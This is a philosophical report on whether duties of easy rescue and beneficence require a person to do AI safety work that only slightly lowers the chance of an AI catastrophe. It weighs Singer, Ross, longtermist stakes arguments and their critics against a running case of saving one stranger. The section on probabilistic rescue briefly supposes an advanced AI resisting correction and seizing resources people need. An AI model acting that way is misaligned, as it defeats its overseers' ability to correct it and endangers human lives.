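# Duties of rescue and beneficence when one can only slightly lower the risk of an AI catastrophe

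## The duty to rescue and the duty of beneficence

The duty of easy rescue is the duty to save someone from serious harm when one can do so with little sacrifice. The duty of beneficence is the broader duty to help others, not only in emergencies, and beyond what one has promised or owes in justice. Nearly everyone accepts both duties in some form. It is fairly clear what they require of someone who walks past a drowning child, but much less clear what they require of someone who could spend some money, or a career, on making a catastrophe from advanced artificial intelligence (AI) slightly less likely. Such efforts have a tiny chance of saving everyone but will almost certainly save no one.

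Consequentialists hold that one must always bring about the best outcome, judged impartially. They can assess a small reduction in risk by multiplying the number of people at risk by the change in probability and comparing the result with the alternatives. Most people instead think that morality leaves them some room to live their own lives, that it forbids certain acts even when those acts would do more good, and that it can matter who needs help and what their relationship to that person is. These non-consequentialists need another account of how much they must sacrifice for a very small chance of preventing very many deaths, and of whether they may instead help people closer to them, where the help is more likely to succeed.

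### The drowning child

Much of the modern debate goes back to *Famine, Affluence, and Morality* (Singer 1972), an essay on the famine in East Bengal. Singer imagined walking past a shallow pond and seeing a child drowning in it. Wading in to save the child would muddy his clothes, but that loss is trivial and the child's death would be very bad, so he ought to wade in. Hardly anyone disagrees. The principle he used to explain this judgement is controversial, and he gave a stronger and a weaker version of it.

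Under the strong version of Singer's principle, people ought to prevent something bad if they can do so without sacrificing anything of comparable moral importance. Under the weak version, which he also called moderate, they ought to prevent something very bad if they can do so without sacrificing anything morally significant. Suppose a woman could save a stranger's life by selling a piano she has played every day for thirty years. Most people would consider the loss of the piano morally significant, but not comparable to a death. She must therefore sell it under the strong version but may keep it under the weak one.

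Singer thought the strong principle was correct. It requires people to give until they reach the level of marginal utility, the point at which giving more would cause them and their dependants as much suffering as it relieved. He offered the weak version because he thought it was undeniable and that even it would radically change ordinary life in rich countries, where people spend so much on things they themselves consider morally insignificant. He was less satisfied with the weak version in a later postscript. The philosopher John Arthur had objected that people disagree about what is morally significant, and that someone might consider dressing well important without being obviously irrational. Singer accepted this and agreed that the weak principle makes the duty too easy to escape.

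Neither version presupposes consequentialism. The *Study Guide* to the essay, in an online textbook on utilitarianism, lists the argument's premises: suffering and death from want are very bad, donations can prevent them, many purchases are morally insignificant, and the weak principle is true. A person can accept all of these without being a utilitarian. Even the strong principle does not justify robbing a neighbour to fund famine relief, because Singer counts doing something wrong in itself among the sacrifices of comparable importance.

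Philosophers agree on the duty only when the sacrifice is small, which is why it is called a duty of "easy" rescue. Many think it extends further. In the *Study Guide*'s example, the rescuer ruins a suit worth several thousand dollars, and Richard Arneson's essay *Moral limits on the demands of beneficence?* starts from the judgement that one ought to save the child even at considerable sacrifice and risk to oneself. Philosophers disagree about where the duty ends between losing a suit and losing one's life.

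### Duties that leave a choice

A person who sees a child drowning in a pond must pull that child out immediately. The duty of beneficence is rarely that specific, and philosophers usually explain this difference with Immanuel Kant's distinction between perfect and imperfect duties. Perfect duties, such as keeping promises, paying debts and telling the truth, require specific acts. An imperfect duty requires adopting an end, such as helping others, but leaves one free to choose when, whom and how much to help, a freedom called latitude.

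Imperfect duties are not weak or optional. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Supererogation* (2002) explains, they bind just as strictly as perfect duties and differ only in how much they leave to personal choice. Somebody who never helps anyone has failed in a duty, but it is not obvious that somebody who gives every month to a hospice and nothing to research on AI has.

In *What Makes Right Acts Right?*, Ross (1930) found Kant too rigid. As Ross read him, a perfect duty never yields to an imperfect one, so one could not break a promise even to relieve distress. Yet most people would think it right to miss a trivial appointment to prevent a serious accident. Ross proposed instead that people have many prima facie duties at once. An act is a prima facie duty if it has some feature, such as keeping a promise, that would make it one's actual duty if no other morally significant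 feature counted against it. He listed duties of fidelity to promises, reparation for past wrongs, gratitude, justice, beneficence, self-improvement and non-maleficence, which is the duty not to injure others. The Routledge Encyclopedia of Philosophy (2011) suggests that one can read these seven as kinds of moral reason, which is probably the easiest way to understand them.

For Ross, the duty of beneficence rests on the mere fact that there are beings whose condition we can improve. It has no special priority over other duties. If someone could do equal good by keeping a promise or by helping a person to whom he had promised nothing, he should keep the promise. Helping comes first only when it would do very great good and the promise is comparatively trivial. Large stakes can therefore outweigh much else, but they are not the only consideration. Ross gives no formula for the weighing. He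 says we must study the situation and form a considered opinion, and he insists that it is never more than an opinion. This is an honest account, but it gives limited guidance to someone choosing between an AI research post and caring for an ageing parent.

### Permissions and prohibitions

Ordinary morality also includes permissions and prohibitions that a simple count of the good one does would leave out. A prerogative is a moral permission to give one's own interests and projects more weight than an impartial count would. Singer rejects prerogatives at the basic level. He thinks it is a useful social arrangement for people to look mainly after their own lives, but one that gives way when an evil is as extreme as starvation. Most non-consequentialists accept prerogatives of some size, as well as side-constraints, which morally forbid certain acts, such as harming, even when those acts would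 do more good. In Ross's standard examples, one may not, in general, kill one person to keep another alive, or steal from one to give alms to another.

Prerogatives make room for supererogatory acts, which are morally good but not required. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, J. O. Urmson revived the topic in 1958 by pointing out that the traditional division of acts into obligatory, indifferent and forbidden has no place for a person who throws himself on an exploding grenade to save others. His act is good, but he would have done nothing wrong by not doing it. People often confuse supererogatory acts with imperfect duties, but morality does require us to fulfil imperfect duties, such as the duty to help others at some point in our lives. Singer does not deny that supererogatory acts may exist, but he thinks people treat as charity help that they in fact owe.

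In *The Rules of Rescue*, Theron Pummer distinguishes requiring reasons from permitting reasons, a distinction that Sinclair sets out and then criticises in *Effective Altruism and Requiring Reasons to Help Others*. A requiring reason for an act tends to make the act a moral requirement. A permitting reason only helps to make an act permissible, by weakening or countering the requiring reasons to do something else. The threat to the child's life gives the passer-by a requiring reason to wade in, and the damage to his clothes is far too weak a permitting reason to counter it. If the pond were instead a river in flood, where he would probably lose a leg, the danger would give him a permitting reason to stay on the bank. It would not count morally against going in, so going in would still be the better act.

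Suppose instead that he could reach the child only by driving over somebody else's leg. He has a strong requiring reason not to do that, so the rescue is wrong. If the same injury would be his own, he is permitted, but not required, to refuse the rescue.

Pummer counts personal sacrifice, autonomy and special connections to particular people and causes as permitting reasons. He also holds that requiring reasons add up, so the reasons to save each member of a large group together defeat the reasons to save each member of a smaller, different group. This matters a great deal when the larger group is all of humanity.

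### A rescue by small probabilities

An AI catastrophe is an event caused by advanced AI that kills a large part of humanity or all of it. Companies are building systems that pursue goals for long periods with little supervision, and nobody yet knows how to guarantee that a system more capable than its makers will pursue the goals they intended. A system with somewhat different goals might, without malice, resist correction or take resources that people need to live. People might also use such systems deliberately to cause harm, for instance to design a pathogen. In 2023 Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two of the scientists who did most to create the technology, signed a one-sentence public statement that listed the risk of extinction from AI alongside pandemics and nuclear war, as did the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic. Other well-informed people think the danger is remote.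 The moral question arises even if the danger is unlikely, as long as it is possible and people can influence it.

AI safety work is research, policy work or funding meant to make such a catastrophe less likely. It is a probabilistic rescue, an act that lowers the chance of harm to people without being sure to save anyone. To assess one, a person needs to know the cost to the agent, the number of people at risk, *N*, and the difference made, *d*, which is the amount by which one agent's act changes the probability of the catastrophe. If that probability would be *p* without the act and *q* with it, then *d* = *p* − *q*, and

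expected lives saved = *N* × *d*.

The difference a person makes is the absolute reduction in risk. Someone who lowers a risk from 10 percent to 9.9 percent makes a difference of one in a thousand, although the risk has fallen by a hundredth of its original size.

In this report's running case, a person can use the same resources either to save one stranger nearby for certain or to do AI safety work that lowers the chance that all 8 billion people die by one in a billion. Saving the stranger is an example of local aid, which means help that is nearly certain to benefit identifiable people nearby. The AI safety work saves 8,000,000,000 × 1/1,000,000,000 = 8 lives in expectation. By that measure it is eight times better than saving the stranger, and it remains better as long as it lowers the risk by more than one in 8 billion. The calculation leaves out everyone not yet born. Its numbers are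 stipulated to keep the arithmetic easy, and whether one person can really lower the risk by one in a billion is a separate, empirical question.

The work saves eight people only on average. It has a one-in-a-billion chance of saving all 8 billion people and otherwise saves nobody, so it raises each person's chance of survival by one in a billion. On Pummer's account, as Sinclair reports it, a requiring reason to save someone is weaker the more likely the effort is to fail. If the reason's strength is proportional to the chance of success, the reason to save each of the 8 billion is about a billionth as strong as the reason to save the stranger. Whether these 8 billion reasons together outweigh the reason to save the stranger depends on how far one lets such weak reasons add up.

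### How the running case differs from the pond

The rescuer at the pond can see the child. In the running case, everyone alive is at risk, including the rescuer, and nobody will ever be able to identify a particular person whom the work saved. Pummer thinks that visibility makes no difference in itself. He imagines a hiker who learns from a red dot on her phone that a boulder is rolling towards a stranger behind a wall. She can pay to send a bulldozer into its path. Her reason to pay is the same whether the stranger is ten feet away or a thousand miles away, and whether or not the phone plays a live video of him screaming. The *Study Guide* says that visibility affects how blameworthy we are for not helping. Ignoring a child we can see shows a worse lack of concern than ignoring one we have only read about, though we have as much reason to help either child.

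Sinclair disagrees. He thinks the passer-by's engagement with the child's plight is what matters at the pond, because it means that walking on amounts to failing to recognise the child as someone who counts. A person can be engaged in this way without seeing the victim or being nearby. In one of Sinclair's cases, George dials a wrong number from New York and reaches Roman, a stranger in Massachusetts, who loses consciousness from a ruptured aneurysm while they talk. If George does not call an ambulance, he commits the same kind of wrong as the passer-by who walks on. A cyclist on his way to work does not commit that wrong if he fails to notice a child near a dangerous river, even though he would have noticed her had he been on the lookout. Sinclair tentatively suggests that donors are usually more like the cyclist.

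If that is right, a person with only a vague idea of AI risk who ignores it does not commit the kind of wrong committed by someone who ignores a child drowning in a pond. It is harder to say the same of people who have studied the danger closely, although it is unclear what engagement with 8 billion people would amount to. Sinclair also acknowledges the obvious reply that failing to engage can itself be wrong.

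In the pond case, the rescuer is also sure to succeed. The *Study Guide* responds to doubts about whether charity works by saying that a passer-by who suspected the child was only playing might still have to wade in, if the chance of helping was high enough relative to the sacrifice. For donations, however, the guide requires a high enough *expected value* instead. The two tests agree at the pond, because with one life at stake the expected value is high only if the chance is. They diverge in the running case, where the expected value is eight lives but the chance of helping is one in a billion, so the example of the playing child doesn't settle that case. Singer himself wrote in his postscript that people have no obligation to give aid unless it is likely to be effective. He was discussing countries that did nothing to slow their population growth, so it would be unfair to hold him to that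 wording here, but the remark shows how natural it is to make likely success a condition of the duty.

In 1930 Ross held that the right act is the one an omniscient agent would see to be right. Someone who follows the evidence and fails to do that act is blameless, but has still not done the right act. If the facts already settle whether a given piece of AI safety work will avert a catastrophe, then it almost certainly will not, and a person who chose it over helping the stranger has very probably done the wrong thing, though blamelessly. A non-consequentialist who wants to take small chances seriously therefore needs duties that depend on the agent's evidence.

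The rescuer at the pond also makes only one sacrifice, getting wet. The running case involves an equal sacrifice and a single choice, so it leaves out the fact that AI risk remains after one contribution. The danger is then almost exactly as large as before, and the case for the next contribution is almost exactly as strong. Enough small sacrifices can add up to a life's work, and how much of that a person must bear is a large, separate question.

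In Singer's pond example, nobody else is there to help, whereas many people could do something about AI. Singer denied that this lessens anyone's obligation, since letting a child drown is still wrong when other people are standing by and doing nothing. He also rejected a more plausible version of the argument, which holds that nobody need give more than £5 because the refugees would have enough if everyone gave that much. The conclusion would follow if everyone did give £5, but they do not. He accepted that what others do can matter, since less may remain to be done once many people have given.

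In a probabilistic rescue, the difference an act makes already takes other helpers into account, because it compares what would happen with and without the act, given what everyone else does. Other helpers may reduce that difference to almost nothing or, where a project needs many contributors, increase it. Once one has worked out the difference, the presence of other helpers is no further excuse, unless one holds, contrary to Singer, that people owe only their fair share.

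There are four positions on the running case. Some hold that because 8 billion lives are at stake, one has a duty to lower the risk, even very slightly, when this takes only a modest sacrifice. Defenders of latitude hold that beneficence leaves people free to choose whom they help, and that saving the stranger is a perfectly good choice. Others hold that one may often decline the sacrifice, but that anyone who makes it must help as much as it allows. And some hold that people in danger now have the first claim, so one should save the stranger before slightly reducing a danger that may never arrive.

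## The view that high stakes create a duty

The best-known argument that even a very small reduction in risk can be a duty comes from longtermism, the view that people should be particularly concerned with how the far future goes. Greaves and MacAskill (2021) defend a strong form of this view in *The Case for Strong Longtermism*. They first argue that in the most important decisions people face today, the options that do the most good overall are nearly the best for the far future, because so many people may live then. A non-consequentialist can accept this and still deny that anyone must choose those options. Greaves and MacAskill therefore give a separate argument about duty, the stakes-sensitivity argument, intended for people who believe in side-constraints and prerogatives.

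### From high stakes to a duty

The argument has two premises:

1. When very much is at stake, no serious side-constraint applies and the agent's prerogatives are comparatively minor, one ought to choose a nearly best option.
2. In the most important decisions people face today, very much is at stake, no serious side-constraint applies and the agent's prerogatives are comparatively minor.

It follows that in those decisions one ought to choose a nearly best option. If the nearly best options are the ones that protect the far future, one ought to choose one of those. Both the stakes and the "ought" are relative to the agent's evidence, so the duty does not depend on whether an effort turns out to avert a catastrophe.

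The premise about when stakes create a duty is meant to be acceptable to almost any non-consequentialist. It is compatible with some permissions and prohibitions holding no matter what is at stake, perhaps including a permission to save one's own child and a prohibition on torture. It implies only that comparatively minor prerogatives give way when the stakes are high enough. Greaves and MacAskill compare it to Singer's weak principle. Richard Chappell's *In defense of stakes sensitivity* calls it "extremely modest", though Charlotte Unruh rejects it.

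Greaves and MacAskill support this view with cases in which ordinary morality responds to the stakes. Kant held that one must not lie even to save a friend's life, and most people think he was wrong because so much more than honesty is at stake. In wartime people may have to give up luxuries, live apart from their families and risk their lives, which nobody could demand of them in normal times. Thomas Nagel observed that public morality is more consequentialist than private morality, and a natural explanation is that governments usually make decisions with more at stake. The wartime case is good evidence that a person's permission to favour her own interests shrinks as the stakes rise, but weaker evidence about cases where the competing interest belongs to someone else who needs help.

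*The Moral Case for Long-Term Thinking* (Greaves, MacAskill and Thornley, 2021) supports the claim that the stakes are high with a calculation. If humanity has a 0.1 percent chance of surviving for another billion years, with ten billion people in each century, the expected number of future people is 100 trillion. If £1 billion of grants would lower the chance of an AI catastrophe by 0.001 percentage points, a £10,000 donation would lower it by one in ten billion, saving 10,000 lives in expectation. The best charities that help people in the short term save about four lives for the same money.

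The claim that prerogatives are minor is most plausible when a person has already decided how much to give and is only choosing where, since a different recipient costs her nothing extra. Greaves and MacAskill also apply it to the choice of a career, which may involve some sacrifice. They admit that it is less clear for the question of how much to give in total. Even if morality caps the sacrifice it can require, they reply, most people in rich countries are nowhere near the cap. (Mogensen has written separately on how demanding longtermism would be.)

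Donating money or changing jobs does not normally violate any side-constraints. Greaves and MacAskill deny that their argument could justify atrocities for the sake of the future, because constraints against serious harm are much closer to absolute and there is almost always another way to do about as much good. They say that France, for example, could have become a liberal democracy without the Terror.

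### Required or merely admirable

Greaves and colleagues claim that protecting the long-term future is morally required, not just admirable, and they use a variation on Singer's pond to explain the difference. A child asks a passer-by to wade in and fetch her football. Her joy would outweigh his annoyance at ruining his clothes, so wading in would have the best consequences, but he does nothing wrong by staying dry. If the child herself is drowning, he must wade in. They explain both judgements by the principle that people must do what has the best effects when those effects are *much* better than those of the alternatives and any difference in personal sacrifice is comparatively small. They think protecting the long-term future is like the drowning case because it does many times as much good as the best short-term efforts.

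However, the drowning child differs from the child who has lost a football in two ways. More good is at stake, and she has a far stronger claim to help. Either difference could explain why the passer-by must wade in. Suppose that by wading in he could return a million footballs to a million children. The total joy might be enormous, and perhaps he should do it, but if he refused, it would be strange to treat him like someone who had let a child drown. To find out whether the size of the total creates the duty, we need cases in which the total is large and every individual claim is small.

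### A large total without a strong claim

Mogensen, in *Staking Our Future* (2019), uses a case of this kind against an earlier form of the argument, which Greaves and MacAskill made in the 2019 version of *The Case for Strong Longtermism*. They held that when the stakes are very high, constraints and prerogatives tend to be outweighed, so one ought to do whatever is best. Mogensen calls this the Stakes Principle. He points out that if "high stakes" means stakes high enough to outweigh constraints and prerogatives, the principle is true by definition and does not help anyone decide when it applies. If it means only that a lot of value is at stake, he thinks the principle is false.

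Mogensen's counterexample comes from T. M. Scanlon. Electrical equipment has fallen on Jones in the transmitter room of a television station and is giving him painful shocks. The only way to free him is to interrupt a World Cup match that has an hour left. Many people think one ought to free Jones however many people are watching. But if the viewers' enjoyment is good, and enough small goods can add up to more than a large one, then with enough viewers the outcome is best if the match continues. So it is not always true that one ought to do what is best, even when a great deal of value is at stake. Mogensen adds that the objection works even if freeing Jones is only permissible rather than required.

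One could reply that freeing Jones is the best outcome because no amount of enjoyment outweighs his agony. Mogensen argues against this in small steps. Relieving many people of pain slightly milder than Jones's would be better than relieving Jones. Relieving a much larger group of slightly milder pain would be better still, and so on down to the annoyance of viewers who miss the match. If "better than" is transitive (when A is better than B and B is better than C, A is better than C), then sparing enough viewers their annoyance is better than freeing Jones.

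The same steps do not show that one *ought* to leave Jones there, because "ought" need not be transitive. Mogensen illustrates this with a runaway train case from Johann Frick and Frances Kamm. One ought to divert the train so that it kills one person rather than let it kill five. One ought to let it kill the five rather than push someone into its path, which would stop the train but leave him with a life barely worth living. But if the person one could push is also the one the diverted train would kill, it is not true that one ought to divert the train rather than push him, because pushing him is better for him and worse for nobody.

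The 2021 version of the premise is weaker, but this objection still applies. Leaving the match on violates no constraint against harming, since the equipment is already hurting Jones, and switching it off would require almost no sacrifice from the rescuer. Unless Jones's claim to be rescued itself counts as a side-constraint, the premise still implies that one ought to leave him there if there are enough viewers. Its defenders could restrict it to cases where the people who would benefit have strong claims of their own. That would fit the drowning child case very well, but a large total benefit would then no longer be enough to create a duty.

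### Better, but not better for anyone

Mogensen's main objection to longtermism instead concerns who would benefit. It starts from what Derek Parfit named the non-identity problem. Who comes into existence depends on which egg and sperm meet, and very small disturbances can change that. Southan's *Summary* of Mogensen's paper gives the example of crossing a street and making a stranger pause, which may alter the timing of many later conceptions. Anything that improves the distant future will therefore also change who lives in it. The people who then exist may be much happier than those who would have existed instead, but none of them is better off than she would have been, because otherwise she would never have been born.

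Mogensen asks whether we can owe such an improvement to anyone, using the example of Hiroko, who is planning to have a child. She has an infection that will cause any child she conceives now to be born blind. If she waits a year, the infection will clear and she will have a sighted child. That would be a different child, so waiting would not benefit the one she would have now. Mogensen assumes that blindness makes a life go less well, and invites readers who disagree to substitute something else.

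Many people think Hiroko ought to wait. Mogensen agrees that waiting would be better but doubts that it is a duty. If her only alternative to conceiving the blind child now were to have no child, it would seem permissible for her to have the blind child. If she could have only a sighted child or no child, it would seem permissible for her to have none. If both are permissible, it is unclear why it would be wrong for her to have a blind child rather than a sighted one.

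This does not prove that she may, because permissions are not always transitive either. For example, one may miss lunch with a friend to save a life at great risk to oneself, and one may stay home and play video games instead of taking that risk, but one may not miss the lunch to play video games. Mogensen claims only that anyone who thinks Hiroko must wait owes an explanation, and he finds none of the obvious ones convincing.

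The burden on Hiroko does not seem to explain why she may have a blind child rather than none but must wait a year rather than have that child now. Staying childless might be too much to require of her, and a year's delay is a small burden, but having the blind child would still seem permissible if she would be equally content with no child. If she must wait because the outcome would be better, then she must also have a happy child rather than none, which hardly anyone believes. Elizabeth Harman proposes that Hiroko harms the blind child by creating her, and that this is wrong when another option would bring similar benefits without the harm. Mogensen replies that a doctor who can save only one of two patients need not choose the one who would recover painlessly over the one who would recover painfully.

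He also thinks that our judgements about Hiroko depend on an idea of what is normal. Few people believe she would have to wait a year to have a child with exceptionally sharp senses instead of ordinary ones. He expects most improvements to the far future to be like that, since future people will probably be richer and healthier than we are anyway.

Hiroko's choice concerns only one child, while longtermists are concerned with the whole future. Mogensen answers by imagining that she faces the same choice repeatedly. If she may conceive without delay once, he argues, she may do so every time, and she may resolve in advance to do so. With enough repetitions, the difference in value between always waiting and never waiting becomes as large as one likes. This step is less secure than the others because, as imperfect duties show, a permission that holds on each occasion need not hold for a lifelong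 policy. If Hiroko may go ahead because nobody would have a complaint against her, repetition changes nothing, since nobody would have a complaint about the whole series either. But if she may go ahead only because one child's extra happiness is too small to create a duty, she might not be permitted to do so every time.

Mogensen explains the permission with a distinction from Joshua Gert that resembles Pummer's distinction between permitting and requiring reasons. For Gert, a single reason can have different amounts of justifying and requiring strength. On what Mogensen calls the Non-Requiring View, the happiness of a person one could create has justifying strength but no requiring strength. That would explain why a couple may have a child even if this burdens other people, but need not have one. In a modified form of the view, he adds that lives not worth living provide requiring reasons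 against creating them.

Greaves and MacAskill reply that this kind of objection would also count against a duty to fight climate change. Most of the damage will fall on people who are not yet born, and any climate policy will affect who those people are, but governments clearly ought to act. A defender of Mogensen's view can appeal to the people alive now whom warming will hurt, and to future lives so bad that there is a duty not to create them. These appeals support some duty to fight climate change, but probably a weaker one than most people believe in.

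### The argument with only the people now alive

Fortunately, somebody who wants to know whether AI safety work is a duty does not have to solve the non-identity problem. An AI catastrophe could kill people who already exist. For the running case, one can restate the argument with only the 8 billion people now alive:

1. When one option would save far more people now alive in expectation than another, no serious side-constraint applies and the personal costs differ little, one ought to choose it.
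2. The AI safety work would save eight people now alive in expectation, while helping the stranger would save one. Neither option violates a side-constraint, and they cost the same.
3. So one ought to do the AI safety work.

In *How Much Should Governments Pay to Prevent Catastrophes?*, Shulman and Thornley similarly argue that governments should do much more about nuclear war, engineered pandemics and AI disasters "even if future generations do not matter at all". Relying mainly on estimates that Toby Ord published in 2020, they put the average American's risk of dying in one of these catastrophes in the next decade at about 1 percent. Those estimates are speculative, especially for AI, and a government can lower the risk by far more than one person can, so their conclusion about governments does not show what any individual must do.

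The objections about future people do not apply to the restated argument. The 8 billion people exist whichever option one chooses, and each of them would be worse off if a catastrophe killed her. Preventing the catastrophe would therefore benefit particular people, and Hiroko's case gives no reason to doubt that they have a claim to help. The argument also no longer depends on whether a large, happy future population is good.

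On Mogensen's view, the happiness of future people would still have justifying strength, which Southan suggests might even be enough to permit us to neglect duties to people who exist now. Someone who did AI safety work instead of saving the stranger could then appeal to future people to justify her choice, even if that appeal could not show that she had to make it.

Leaving out future people also makes the stakes much smaller. Lowering the risk by one in a billion saves 100,000 lives in expectation if we count the 100 trillion expected future people, but only eight if we count just the people now alive. The change matters even more for the £10,000 donation. If the donation lowers the risk by one in ten billion, it saves 0.8 lives in expectation among people now alive, fewer than the four that the best short-term charities would save. It would save more than four only if £1 billion of grants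 lowered the risk by more than 0.005 percentage points, five times as much as Greaves and colleagues assumed. They meant their figure to be cautious, so a reduction that large may well be possible, but the restated argument depends on the true figure far more than the original did.

The restriction also does not answer the objection about adding up small claims. Each person gains a one-in-a-billion improvement in safety, which Greaves and MacAskill estimate is about what a seat belt gives someone on a one-mile drive, whereas the stranger will die without help.

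Some philosophers think one should always meet the strongest individual claim, however many weaker ones compete with it. Others hold partially aggregative views, on which weaker claims can together outweigh a stronger one, but only if they are close enough to it in strength. In *Strong Longtermism and the Challenge from Anti-Aggregative Moral Views*, Heikkinen (2022) says that a claim gets weaker as the chance of benefiting falls. In his example, Sarah can give $1 million in cash to about a thousand very poor households or fund AI research that has a tiny chance of greatly benefiting a vast number of future people. He concludes that the most plausible of these views favour the cash. His reasoning depends on how small each person's chance is, so it applies equally to people who are already alive. Emma Curran has developed the objection from aggregation further.

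Greaves and MacAskill think this objection also proves too much. A Briton deciding whether to fight in the Second World War, or a citizen deciding whether to vote, could expect to benefit any other particular person only very slightly, yet at least some people in such positions have a duty to act. Heikkinen answers that partially aggregative views do not dismiss small claims in general. On these views, one may have a duty to vote on an ordinary day, but if voting meant leaving someone to die, one should save that person instead.

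The voter's situation resembles the running case, since one vote almost certainly changes nothing but has a very small chance of deciding the result for everyone. But voters do not usually have to abandon anyone to vote, and Greaves and MacAskill concede in a footnote that none of their examples involves giving up a chance to save many identified people. Their examples therefore support a duty to do AI safety work when the alternative is a slightly more comfortable life, but they offer much less support for a duty to do it instead of saving the stranger.

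Mogensen and Heikkinen both deny that identified people, such as the stranger, have absolute priority. Mogensen says nobody should take seriously the view that saving one identified person matters more than giving a small chance of survival to each member of another group, however large. On that view, we should save one patient rather than vaccinate a population, even if the vaccine would save billions of people. Heikkinen follows Frick in treating the strongest individual claim as only one of the things that matter, and he stipulates that the AI research in Sarah's case is better in expectation, but not overwhelmingly so.

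These concessions do not settle the running case. A vaccination campaign will almost certainly save many people, even though nobody knows in advance whom, whereas the AI safety work will almost certainly save nobody. An advantage of eight to one also may not be overwhelming. Someone who thinks that only a huge advantage can outweigh an identified person's claim might have been persuaded by the ratio of 100,000 to one that included future people. If only people now alive count, she can consistently save the stranger.

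## The view that we may choose whom to help

A person who wants to save the stranger can also defend her choice without weighing the stranger's claim against anybody else's. In *Against a Moral Duty to Make the Future Go Best*, a chapter in Greaves, Barrett and Thorstad's *Essays on Longtermism* (2025), Charlotte Unruh argues that the duty of beneficence is limited in principle. On her view, we must help others often enough, but we have no general duty to do what is best for them, even when that would take little sacrifice. If she is right, somebody who already helps often enough needs no excuse for packing boxes at a food bank and leaving AI safety work to other people.

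### A limit or an exemption

According to the stakes-sensitivity argument, an opportunity to do a great deal of good creates a duty unless a side-constraint or a serious prerogative prevents it. On this view, prerogatives are exemptions from an otherwise unlimited duty. Unruh thinks this gets beneficence wrong. For her, a prerogative is people's freedom to make their own choices about helping others.

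The two views have different implications when changing one's choice requires no sacrifice. Suppose Maria volunteers at a food bank every Saturday morning. She learns that a group working on AI policy needs a volunteer for the same hours, and she would enjoy either job equally. If prerogatives are exemptions based on personal sacrifice, she cannot claim one, and she must switch if the AI group would do far more good. On Unruh's view, Maria doesn't need an exemption because she has no duty to switch.

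Ross's view gives Unruh little support here. The Routledge Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Deontological Ethics* (2011) attributes to him an unlimited duty to do as much good as possible without breaching one's other duties, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Demands and Permissions/Prerogatives* groups his view with consequentialism on how much morality demands. The Routledge entry notes that other deontologists can say a person has at some point done enough, though it is hard to say where that point is. Unruh's "often enough" is vague in the same way, but so are many ordinary duties that few people doubt, such as the duty to visit one's parents.

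David Wiggins thought that Ross had failed to apply his own best idea to beneficence. Ross complained that utilitarians ignore "the highly personal character of duty", yet he described beneficence as a general duty to promote what is good. In an essay on Ross's criticism of consequentialism, Wiggins replied that beneficence is personal too. A beneficent person helps this neighbour or that cause because she thinks each important in itself, not to increase the total amount of good in the world. Wiggins treats the general duty as a template for more specific duties, which depend on who the agent is, what she has already committed herself to and who needs help. Many of the acts that the general duty recommends are optional.

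Wiggins also said that beneficence is restricted "by its true nature", and Unruh borrows the phrase. Richard Chappell, who defends the stakes-sensitivity argument, points out that Wiggins was making a different point, that beneficence gives us no reason at all to commit an atrocity for the sake of a good result. The stakes-sensitivity argument already excludes such acts. Unruh can therefore rely only on the idea that beneficence is personal. Chappell accepts that idea and also thinks we should help people for their own sakes. But the personal character of beneficence does not show that it is limited, because a nurse who cares about every patient on her ward for that patient's own sake will still prefer saving five of them to saving one.

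Kant's imperfect duties may offer better support. *Kant on Imperfect Duties* describes a dispute between two interpretations. On the rigorist interpretation, one may never pass up a chance to help others merely to pursue a personal interest unrelated to morality. On the latitudinal interpretation, one sometimes may, so a person could go to a concert on an evening when she might have helped at a shelter. The dispute is about helping others versus pleasing oneself, and neither interpretation, as stated, ranks one act of beneficence above another. Maria could therefore accept even the rigorist interpretation and stay at the food bank, since she is giving up one way of helping for another. Noggle (2009), in *Give Till It Hurts?*, uses imperfect duties to defend a moderate answer to Singer's question of how much one must give. To settle Maria's case, imperfect duties must also leave people free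 to choose between acts that do very different amounts of good.

Someone who has really adopted the end of helping others usually cares how much she helps. If she says she has this end but is indifferent between helping one person and helping a thousand, we may doubt that she has it. The view that we may choose whom to help is more plausible when the options are roughly comparable, or when nobody can tell which is better.

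### Reasons to care less about the distant future

Unruh suggests that the strength of our reasons to help depends on our commitments, intentions and relationships, as well as or instead of the number of interests at stake. Riedener, in *Authenticity, Meaning and Alienation*, a chapter in the same volume, explains why such considerations might favour people alive now over people in the distant future. One of his examples is the choice the United States faced between helping Ukraine and investing in AI safety.

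Riedener does not think that distance in time matters in itself. If a benefit were 99.99 percent as important as the same benefit a year earlier, our interests would be more than 10⁴³ times as important as those of people living a million years from now. But if the whole universe were to freeze at midnight for a thousand years, without anybody noticing, one would have no less reason today to buy a present for a partner's coming birthday, even though the freeze would delay the birthday by a thousand years. We may owe more to relatives, friends or people who have benefited us, but we should still care considerably about strangers, and the number of future strangers may be enormous. Riedener therefore looks for reasons to care less about distant future people than about strangers alive today.

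Riedener bases the first on authenticity. In his example, Leah teaches Zen but finds meditation tedious and doesn't believe the philosophy. Her life seems inauthentic because she acts for something whose value she doesn't appreciate. Riedener thinks we are in a similar position towards people in a million years. They might enjoy "schmusic", performances in which magnets move around an audience that can sense magnetic fields. We could not appreciate that, and we can't list the things that will make their lives good, so we can only aim at their welfare in the abstract. Somebody who gives to Oxfam doesn't know exactly how her money will help either, but she knows what friendship and achievement are and why they matter.

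Riedener's other reason is that good results add more meaning to a life when they come from who one is than when they come about by accident. In his example, Egan donates sperm, and Djamila uses it to have a daughter, Imani, whom she brings up with great care. Egan later claims that Imani's happy life gives as much meaning to his life as to Djamila's. Riedener thinks he is wrong, because Imani's virtues and friendships express Djamila's character and concerns and hardly express his. Someone whose donation today leads, through thousands of years of other events, to a wonderful life is more like Egan than Djamila.

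Riedener thinks we should do much more for the future than we do. He objects only to treating people alive now as tie-breakers between options that are equally good in the long run. His argument depends on future lives being very different from ours, and on welfare consisting partly of goods such as friendship and achievement. If only pleasure mattered, we could appreciate the pleasures of the distant future well enough.

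A more important limitation for AI risk is that a catastrophe's victims would include everyone now alive, and we understand well what they would lose. Riedener grants that if we could save quadrillions of contemporaries "rather directly", this would outweigh almost anything else, but AI safety work is seldom direct. If a researcher's memo averted a disaster by changing one decision in a long chain, the survival of 8 billion people would depend heavily on luck and express her character only faintly. His argument about meaning may therefore still have some force even when only present people count, but it would be strange to give it much weight against 8 billion lives.

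We may owe distant future people something even if we care less about them. In *Intergenerational Moral Inequality and the Long-Term Future*, Floris (2026) argues that we have directed duties to them, although weaker ones than we have to each other. A directed duty is owed to a particular person, so breaking it wrongs that person. It leaves less room for choice than beneficence does, because that person has a complaint if we spend the effort elsewhere.

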